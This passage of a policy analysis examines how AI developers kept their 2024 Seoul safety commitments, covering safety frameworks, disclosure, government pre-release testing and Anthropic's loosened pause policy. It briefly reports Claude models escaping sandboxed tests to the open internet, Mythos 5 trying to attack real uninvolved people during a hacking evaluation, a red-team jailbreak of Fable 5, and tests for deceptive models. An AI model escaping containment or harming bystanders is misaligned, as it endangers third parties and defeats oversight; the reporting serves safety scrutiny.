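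How close a company is to the frontier better explains whether it published a framework. The American companies that published one include the developers of the strongest models, who had the most reason to think about severe risks and the most staff to write about them. The pattern has exceptions, since Magic, a small start-up, published a framework with thresholds, while Mistral, a much better-known developer, did not.

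None of the three Chinese signatories is among the twelve companies METR lists, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also found that none had fulfilled the commitments. Only Zhipu had signed at the summit itself. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the organisers had approached Chinese companies beforehand, and the others were not necessarily absent for lack of interest. In December 2024, a group of Chinese companies made similar commitments at home.

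Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory that had not signed at Seoul, came closer than any other Chinese organisation to doing what the Seoul text asked. In 2025 it published a detailed risk management framework with Concordia AI, along with results from its own tests of frontier risks. The three Chinese signatories did not publish the frameworks they had promised.

### Five American frameworks after the inauguration

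Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Magic had published their frameworks before 20 January 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the first ten days of February, and NVIDIA had done so by March. More than half of the American frameworks were therefore published after the change of president.

Some of the companies also said why they were publishing. Meta released its framework "in line with the commitment we made at last year's global AI Seoul Summit", according to text archived by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies. IBM referred to Seoul in the same week. Both companies seem to have been willing to be seen keeping a promise to foreign governments about AI safety.

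The four February frameworks are weaker evidence of persistence than they seem. A large company does not write a document like this in three weeks, so the companies probably did most of the work under President Biden. They also published the frameworks before Vice President Vance's speech in Paris on 11 February. Trump had already revoked Biden's order, but the companies had heard little about what the new administration thought of voluntary pledges, and they had a deadline to meet.

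More tellingly, METR still counted all the American frameworks in December 2025. Anthropic revised its policy in March and May 2025, and by the end of the year OpenAI was on its second version and Google on its third. The companies maintained these documents even though the White House was not asking for them. But new laws in California and Europe were beginning to require frameworks, so after about the autumn of 2025 it is hard to attribute their survival to the Seoul promise.

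The two American companies without a framework, IBM and Inflection AI, did not publish one after the deadline. Neither did the six foreign companies that had missed it, so Washington's attitude cannot be the main reason they did not publish. There was no penalty for missing the deadline, and nobody set a new one.

### The Midas Project's grades

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the original sixteen signatories nine days after the deadline. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker recorded whether each company had publicly fulfilled every part of the promise by 10 February. The grades reflect how good the commitments were as written and, where there was evidence, how well each company had carried them out.

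The Midas Project found that ten of the sixteen companies fell short on at least one component of their commitments. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The Midas Project did not name those six in its press release, but METR's count also leaves out six of the original sixteen. If they are the same companies, the other four of the ten had published something but not done everything they had promised. Meta and xAI would be two of those four, because the Midas Project named both among the ten.

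It also criticized the better companies, and found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete everywhere, including at OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing the dangers that safety experts worry about, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

Letter grades like these depend heavily on how much the grader penalizes vagueness, and another group could reasonably have given Anthropic an A or a C. The finding that ten companies fell short is more reliable, though it doesn't cover Magic, NVIDIA, MiniMax or 01.AI, which had just joined.

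### xAI's draft and what followed

xAI shows how much a yes-or-no count can hide. On 10 February 2025, the day of the deadline, xAI (2025) published eight pages marked as a draft. They were to apply only to "future models not currently in development", which left out every version of Grok, its chatbot, that people could then use.

The draft listed six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. It gave "X%" and an example in brackets instead of actual thresholds. The examples were fairly strict. xAI suggested a limit of 15% on a test of practical virology, where the best models of January 2025 scored 35.4% and expert virologists averaged 22.1%. It suggested 30% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, where the leading model in 2024 had scored 35%. xAI intended to choose the real figures later and promised an updated version within three months.

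xAI's three months ended on 10 May without a new text, as the Midas Project pointed out and Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The final framework, dated 20 August (xAI, 2025), no longer exempted current models and set two real thresholds, but neither came from the six tests of dangerous skills. xAI would deploy a model that answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test xAI had built with the biosecurity group SecureBio, and lied less than half the time on a test of honesty. These thresholds limited how often a model gave forbidden answers or lied, whereas the draft's examples had limited how well it could do on dangerous tasks.

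At the end of December, xAI (2025) rewrote its framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, and kept both thresholds. It also adopted the state's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. In August, xAI had set the minimum at more than 100 deaths.

On 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) issued a version with no numerical thresholds. It is broader in other respects, adding the danger of large-scale manipulation, covering cyberattacks in more detail and committing xAI to a full risk assessment at least once a year. xAI undertakes to proceed only with models whose risks it finds "acceptable", but it publishes no figure for what is acceptable. Anyone with access to Grok could have checked it against the August limit on lying, because the honesty test is public, but nobody outside the company can check it against the June 2026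 version.

METR correctly counts xAI among the companies that have published a safety framework. However, xAI did not produce one with actual thresholds until fifteen months after the Seoul summit, and those thresholds lasted ten months.

### What a framework can leave out

According to METR, all twelve frameworks describe safeguards for releasing a model, some form of accountability and a way of updating the document. Eleven cover protecting model weights, but only nine have capability thresholds and seven commit the company to tests designed to bring out everything a model can do. Thorough testing matters because a careless test can make a dangerous model look safe.

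Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA published the three frameworks without thresholds. Cohere's concentrates on harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, which are real problems for its business customers but mostly not the severe risks the Seoul commitments were meant to address. Counting only frameworks with thresholds widens the gap between the American signatories and the rest. By that test, eight of the eleven American companies kept the promise, and of the nine others, only G42 did.

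Some thresholds constrain a company more than others. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is one of the stronger ones. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices (people with only basic training in the field) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the same people could have done with the tools available in 2021. It commits not to deploy a model at that level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

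This threshold specifies who receives the help, what they could make with it and what OpenAI must then do. The fixed baseline is especially useful because, if OpenAI compared each new model with the latest tools, each might add too little to cross the threshold even as the total danger grew. OpenAI still decides what help is "meaningful" and which safeguards are sufficient.

xAI's limit on lying, in force from August 2025 until June 2026, is a weak threshold. It uses a test called MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The limit was a dishonesty rate of less than one in two, so a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. This was also the only number that xAI set for the risk of losing control of a model. It is perfectly precise, more so than OpenAI's threshold, but it allows too much. xAI gave no reason for choosing one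 half, a figure that had first appeared as an example in the February draft.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

Researchers at the risk-management group SaferAI scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified, and seven scored zero on internal audit. The researchers also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for their most significant decisions, including whether to pause development, so an outsider often can't tell whether a company kept its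 word.

Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for a young industry held to the standards of nuclear power. They therefore also calculated that a company would score 51%, almost three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion from its competitors. Much of the shortfall thus comes from companies not doing things that at least one AI company already does. The scores measure what companies wrote down, and their actual practice could be better or worse.

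### Promises to their own government

Companies' treatment of the Seoul commitments can be compared with their treatment of a domestic promise, the White House commitments of 2023. Wang and colleagues took their 30 yes-or-no questions from the wording of the White House commitments, with two to seven questions for each. For example, they turned the commitment on research into risks to society into four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

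The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published, and ignored leaks and press reports. Each company could therefore influence its score by choosing what to disclose, but it could also lose points for work it had done and not published. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. The yes-or-no scoring is also crude, since a token effort can earn the same point as a serious one.

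The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the highest scores. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each scored at least 60%, against an average of 53%. Companies that had signed earlier tended to score higher. For six of the eight commitments, at least one company earned full marks, so most of the promises could be kept and documented. Meta, NVIDIA, IBM, Inflection AI and Cohere were among the companies that scored zero for protecting model weights.

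Ten companies made both the White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, and they fall into the same two groups each time. The six that scored highest on the White House list all published Seoul frameworks with thresholds. Of the other four, NVIDIA and Cohere published frameworks without thresholds, IBM published its governance summary and Inflection AI published nothing. A company that was good at keeping promises to Washington was also good at keeping them to London and Seoul, which suggests that the kind of company matters more than which government it made the promise to. (For Cohere, which is Canadian, both promises were to foreign governments.)

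Ten companies are a small sample, and the two measures overlap. Wang and colleagues counted safety frameworks as evidence, so a company with a good one could earn points on both. Both measures also favour large companies with the resources to write many documents. Because the White House scores stop at the end of 2024, they cannot show whether companies became more careless about those promises after the government that had asked for them left office.

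Wang and colleagues recommend requiring companies that make such a pledge to report what they have done on each point, for instance six months later. The Seoul text came closer to this than the White House list because it required one public document by a known date. The Midas Project could therefore grade the companies within nine days of the deadline, whereas Wang and colleagues had to search hundreds of documents for evidence.

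## Did they keep disclosing what they knew and letting governments test new models?

American companies kept disclosing what they knew and letting governments test new models after January 2025, but they did so less reliably for the public and foreign governments than for Washington. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, three weeks before publishing any safety report on it, and took five months to confirm that UK AISI had tested it. Over the same period, the US institute went from having agreements with two companies to having them with five. UK AISI also tested many of the strongest models, but in September 2026 Anthropic, and then reportedly OpenAI, withheld new models from it. South Korea's institute signed agreements to exchange methods, with no announced right to test models before release.

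### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Developers usually publish a new model with a model card, also called a system card, which describes how they built and tested the model and what dangers they found. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without one, while advertising that the model led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that a spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The reporters also asked whether the British or American institute had tested it, and got no answer. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

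On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was "experimental". Google wanted to try the model out on a limited scale first and document it at the full launch. But TIME pointed out that days earlier Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

The information came out in stages over the next five months. TIME traces these stages, as does *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns against the AI race.

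| Date in 2025 | What Google disclosed |
| --- | --- |
| 25 March | Nothing about safety testing |
| 2 April | That it had run its own tests before release (statement to a journalist) |
| 16 April | A short model card that did not mention outside testers |
| 28 April | A 17-page update with results of specific tests, and a mention of unnamed "third-party external testers" |
| Late June | A longer technical report, with the testers still unnamed |
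| 29 August | The names of four outside testers, including UK AISI (statement to a journalist) |

The first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro ran to six pages by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's. Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". The April update was much more useful. In it, Google concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) also says the company's policy was to publish one detailed technical report per model family, after general release. Under that policy, the fullest account of the risks comes out only after the model is widely available.

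On 29 August, British lawmakers used PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) to accuse Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. They called the release of Gemini 2.5 "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Newspapers counted 60 signatories and the campaign's page lists 63, from both houses of Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that UK AISI and other outsiders had checked the model, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). Google told TIME that the other outsiders included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that UK AISI had received the model only after its release.

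### Did Google break its word?

The lawmakers' case under paragraph I is weak. They wrote that Google had committed to safety tests "before deploying" a model, with input from "independent third-party evaluators" as appropriate. In the copy archived by AGORA, those two phrases come from separate sentences. Companies promise to assess a model's risks before deployment, but the sentence saying they should also consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" sets no deadline. Outsiders have only Google's word that it ran its own tests before 25 March, but if it did, it kept this promise, even though UK AISI saw the model late.

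In paragraph VII, companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments, again without a deadline. A report published 22 days after a model's release is therefore not clearly a breach, but it is late by any ordinary standard, because people have spent three weeks using a model whose risks they could not read about. Google's excuse was still poor. The Seoul text does not define deployment, but a model that anyone can use for free has been deployed in the normal sense of the word, whatever the company calls it.

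The lawmakers have a much better case under Paragraph VIII, on which they mainly relied. Google had promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models. Journalists asked it exactly that in April, and it answered in August. The phrase "third-party external testers" shows that somebody outside the company was involved, but not how.

Paragraph VIII can fairly be read as requiring only a general description of a company's practice, not a list of testers for each model. But that doesn't excuse Google's refusal to answer a direct question. Google could have complied in one sentence, even if only to say that no government had tested the model yet.

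The lawmakers demanded that Google define deployment as the point when the public gets access, set a timetable for safety reports, and name the testers of each model and the dates of their tests. These requests are sensible, but the Seoul text contains none of them. The dispute showed that the text was loosely drafted as much as it showed that Google had broken a promise.

Google had made a more specific promise to the US government in the 2023 White House commitments, agreeing to publish a report for every major release more powerful than the existing frontier. Each report was to cover safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. Gemini 2.5 Pro qualified, according to Google's own advertising. Yet the politicians who criticized the company were British. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had singled out Google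 because DeepMind is based in London, and that it was also concerned about other companies.

### OpenAI, Meta and xAI

OpenAI released Deep Research, a research tool, in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. It said it had tested the tool rigorously before release. OpenAI also announced that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and the company's o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, so if the comparison was right, OpenAI's decision was consistent with them, but the company decides which of its own models count as frontier.

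OpenAI then began publishing its safety reports sooner. TIME reported that GPT-5 and other recent launches, unlike Deep Research, had one on the day of release.

Meta published a model card for Llama 4, but Nolan found it about as brief as Google's first one, and safety researchers criticised it. Brevity matters more for Llama than for Gemini because people can download the Llama models, and Meta cannot take them back. xAI seems to have disclosed less than Meta. TIME reported on 29 August that it had released no safety report for Grok 4, which came out in July.

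Nolan and Kahn suggested in April 2025 that both the political change and growing rivalry might be leading companies to retreat from their promises. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, whom they interviewed, stressed the pressure to be first and best. Later cases fit rivalry better, because OpenAI returned to same-day reports while Washington's attitude stayed the same, and companies under the same government disclosed very different amounts. But these are only a few releases, and Washington's loss of interest may also have influenced companies that were rushing to compete.

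Companies sometimes published unflattering material in 2026. Anthropic, which now issues Risk Reports on its models, released a review of four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be cut off from it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then, laws in California and Europe had begun to require some reporting, so disclosures from 2026 are weaker evidence that a voluntary promise still mattered.

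### American testing grew

On 29 August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum giving the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* presented the agreements as building on President Biden's executive order and the companies' voluntary commitments. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

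President Trump revoked the order less than five months later, but the testing continued. On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the new administration's instructions. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

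Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do without them. The terms also allow staff from other agencies to take part and some of the work to happen in classified settings. Eight months after TIME found no public safety report on Grok 4, xAI had agreed to let the federal government examine its models before release.

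The purpose of the testing had narrowed. In 2024 the institute and the companies were to study safety risks and ways to reduce them. NIST's 2026 announcement focuses on national security and on understanding "the state of international AI competition", and it does not mention the British institute or any other foreign partner. It also does not list the 40 evaluations or their results. Paragraph VII allows such confidentiality, but outsiders cannot tell what the tests found or whether a company changed anything because of them.

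The public also knows little about what companies share earlier in a model's development. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, reads paragraph VII alongside paragraph I, under which companies assess risks before and during training "as appropriate". Companies and institutes have publicly described tests only of models that already exist, often days before launch.

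### What Britain tested, and when

UK AISI has tested models both before and after release. Testing before release can lead a company to delay the launch, add a safeguard or restrict who gets the model. Testing afterwards can lead only to repairs and warnings, though it may last longer and catch more.

| Model | UK AISI's access |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, March 2025) | After release |
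| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | Results six days after the announcement; Anthropic never made the model public |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, June 2026) | Before release |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, June 2026) | Testing in July, after release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, September 2026) | Not before release |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Before release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November 2026) | Results on 1 December, after release; start of access not stated |

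The institute began from a weaker position than its American counterpart. In the spring of 2024, three of four leading developers had reportedly not given it the early access it expected after Bletchley, Computer Weekly noted. Two years later it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In its tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

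Because companies let it test new models regularly, the institute can measure trends as well as single models. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, The Decoder reported.

Early access can be short, however. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, described the team's testing in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). Within a few hours of getting access, the testers had found a jailbreak that made the model answer malicious questions one at a time. After two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, and they reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later said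 that no tester had found a universal jailbreak before the launch, but the British post describes less than three days of work, so the failure to find one is not very reassuring.

A month later, a test of a model already in use produced a worse result. During one of UK AISI's hacking evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people uninvolved in the task by tampering with software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. Such findings take months of work with a model, and no company has offered a foreign institute that much time before a launch.

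Since the dispute over Gemini, Google has also announced more joint work with UK AISI on AI safety and security, in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*.

### South Korea and Japan exchange methods

South Korea was the other government that collected the Seoul commitments, but its institute has received much less. In June 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, which already had agreements with the American, British and Japanese institutes. The two will work on a global framework for evaluating AI security and on safety assessments suited to the Korean language and society, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). Digital Today, a South Korean news site, adds that they will share methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields.

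Neither account of the memorandum mentions access to unreleased models, and the parties left the details to a later meeting. The memorandum is useful to an institute that wants to learn how to test, but it is not comparable to the American memorandums of 2024, which provided for access to major new models before release.

Japan's institute had signed a similar document with OpenAI on 29 May. Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) describes it as an agreement to explore cooperation, exchange views and share insights on evaluation methods.

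Anthropic reached an agreement with South Korea in the same month as OpenAI. It announced a memorandum with the science ministry when it opened its Seoul office (Anthropic, 2026). Digital Today reported that, under the memorandum, the company and the Korean institute will cooperate on safety evaluations of models and of AI agents, which act on their own over many steps. This comes closer to testing, since evaluating a model requires using it, but the evaluations could use models already on sale.

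Anthropic signed days after Washington cut Korean organisations off from the company's best models. Earlier in June, the Korea Internet & Security Agency, SK Telecom and Samsung had gained access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for approved partners who look for security flaws. They lost it under the American export directive of 12 June, according to The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*. Their access was for cyber defence, not safety testing, but the directive did not distinguish between the two.

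### Who can withdraw access

The June directive required a licence for any foreigner to access Mythos or Fable, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Foreign testing institutes were not exempt. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) counts restricted access for such institutes among the harms, and argues that it weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis. The EU had negotiated for weeks to get Mythos and lost it within days. The controls were brief, but they showed that an American company could not promise a foreign government continued access, because its own government could forbid it.

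The next interruption looked at first like a company's choice. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI, although comparable American organisations had received it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described British fears of a "protectionist" trend. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. The Financial Times called this the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, but that claim seems to conflict with Google's admission about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

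The British government played down the decision, pointing out that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI has more capacity than CAISI. If he is right, an American test does not fully replace a British one. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expected more such decisions because Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset.

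By 25 September there were reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would withhold new models from UK AISI (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute would keep its access to models before release. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, attributed the interruption to a White House hold.

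If that is correct, the hold is the clearest case so far of the home government obstructing something companies had been doing in the spirit of the Seoul commitments. It came from a White House worried about powerful models, and it seems to have lasted weeks rather than months. It is uncertain whether the hold explains Anthropic's earlier decision not to give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, because OpenAI gave the institute a new model at about the same time.

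Neither company broke the Seoul commitments by withholding a model from outside testers. Paragraph I requires them only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and its phrase "other bodies their governments deem appropriate" gives Washington some say over which foreign institutes count. Paragraph VIII requires a company to explain how outsiders take part, but not to justify leaving one out.

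CAISI's access is voluntary too, though a company would be more reluctant to refuse it because the same government can restrict its exports. After the Mythos 5.1 report, Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The EU has partly done this through legal powers to evaluate general-purpose models, but Britain has not.

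Even so, UK AISI still had more access to OpenAI's models than an ordinary customer at the end of the year. On 1 December 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models, tested with OpenAI's safeguards off, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity.

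## What became of the promise not to build or deploy a model whose risks could not be contained?

At Seoul, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all promised not to build or deploy a model whose risks they could not contain. Their own safety frameworks now weaken that promise or make it depend on what rivals do. Anthropic made the largest change. On 24 February 2026 it dropped an implied commitment to pause in such cases, and said it could not commit to the strongest safeguards on its own. The loosening began before Washington's retreat, with a clause that Anthropic widened in October 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI still held models back in the autumn of 2026, but at their own discretion.

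### How Anthropic's halt worked

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. It later described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The safeguards came in numbered sets called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the default. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make and use a weapon of mass destruction. ASL-3 safeguards had to withstand persistent misuse and attempts by non-state hackers to steal the model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly undefined.

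Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) explains what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. Anthropic would first take interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or moving its weights to an isolated network. If those fell short, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. Until it had secured the weights, it would not train another equally capable model, and it would pause the training of any model that reached the same level. The company expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

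Anthropic also committed to treating a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below that threshold.

This was close to the promise to halt, since it covered development as well as release, and Anthropic wrote that the policy "helps satisfy" its Seoul commitments. The company also seems to have counted departures from its rules as breaches. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists lapses it admitted in October 2024, including a round of evaluations it finished three days late and tests that left out some basic techniques. It judged that none of these lapses had made its models much less safe.

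### The competitor clause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. Williams and Freund quote this clause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and trace how Anthropic widened it. They write for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, but give their own views.

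Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 15 October 2024, three weeks before the US presidential election. Under it, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. The policy no longer required that the other developer be a bad actor or that catastrophe be imminent.

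To use the clause, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote to a paragraph on how the company changes its policy, and many readers thought the commitment to pause was unconditional. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

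The Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do. When Anthropic signed it in May 2024, the company's own policy had a narrow emergency exception. Within five months Anthropic replaced that with a much wider one, while Joe Biden was still president and his administration supported voluntary safety pledges.

### Thresholds that moved as models approached them

A company can also weaken a promise to halt by changing the threshold that triggers the halt or redefining the required safeguards. Anthropic made several such changes in 2025 and 2026 and gave a technical reason for each.

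In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was building models at the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the dangers ASL-3 addressed did not depend on a few employees stealing a model. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it activated ASL-3 for the first time and had to meet it.

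Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections without being sure that its models had reached the threshold. It could no longer make a strong case that they had not, so its rules required it to assume they had. This is the best evidence that the old policy changed what the company did.

The threshold for automated AI research moved further. Under version 2.2, if a model could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had made the risk of the model pursuing its own goals acceptably low. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

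Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold, leaving one for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. By July 2026 Anthropic had redefined the remaining threshold. It would now be met if a model could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled for reasons that probably included automation. If AI did much of the research but overall progress stayed steady, the threshold would not be met.

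Anthropic says that the idea has "proven difficult to operationalize". This is believable, since nobody had needed to measure it before and some of the difficulties only appear once models get close to the threshold. Still, a threshold gives outsiders little assurance if the company can change it when a model approaches, and the July threshold is much higher than the one Opus 4.6 was approaching in February.

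### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
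| --- | --- | --- |
| Required safeguards are not ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal of the model, deletion of its weights or a pause in training | No general duty to pause |
| A rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own, after acknowledging the risk and pressing for regulation | Anthropic never committed to the strongest safeguards, so has nothing to lower |
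| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Same rules as in any other case | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| State-backed hackers might steal a very capable model | ASL-4 security required | Stronger security recommended to the whole industry |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required above the threshold | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards at each release | A Risk Report every three to six months and a public Roadmap of goals |

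Anthropic kept a duty to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead, as set out in the table. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can argue convincingly that the model's risks are contained. Anthropic must then match those competitors, and delay until it does. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up, but not a delay.

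These conditions will rarely apply. "Highly capable" refers to the automated-research threshold, and Anthropic needs either "clear evidence" that nobody else will soon have such a model or strong evidence about the private safety work of all its competitors. It admits it will often lack this information. Anthropic does not have to delay in the ordinary case, where several companies are close in capability and some are careless.

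Williams and Freund say the change reversed Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals did not keep up. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals do the same, or if it is far enough ahead. Both policies can lead to the same result if rivals are careless, but under the old one Anthropic had to announce that it was lowering its standards.

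Some of that accountability, once required for using the old exit, is now a condition for publishing a Risk Report. If Anthropic thinks the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees aspects of the company's governance.

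The introduction to version 3.0 does not repeat the statement that the policy helps to satisfy the Seoul commitments.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) said three problems had together made the old policy unworkable: a "zone of ambiguity" about what models can do, "an anti-regulatory political climate", and requirements that would be very hard for one company to meet.

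Anthropic found it hard to tell whether its models had crossed a threshold. It had hoped that a crossing would be clear enough to show governments and competitors as a reason to act together. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

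Anthropic wrote that "government action on AI safety has moved slowly", that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". Its 2023 plan had relied on governments joining in before the most expensive safeguards were required. Of the four companies, Anthropic says most directly that the political mood in Washington affected a halt provision, although it presents this as one reason among several.

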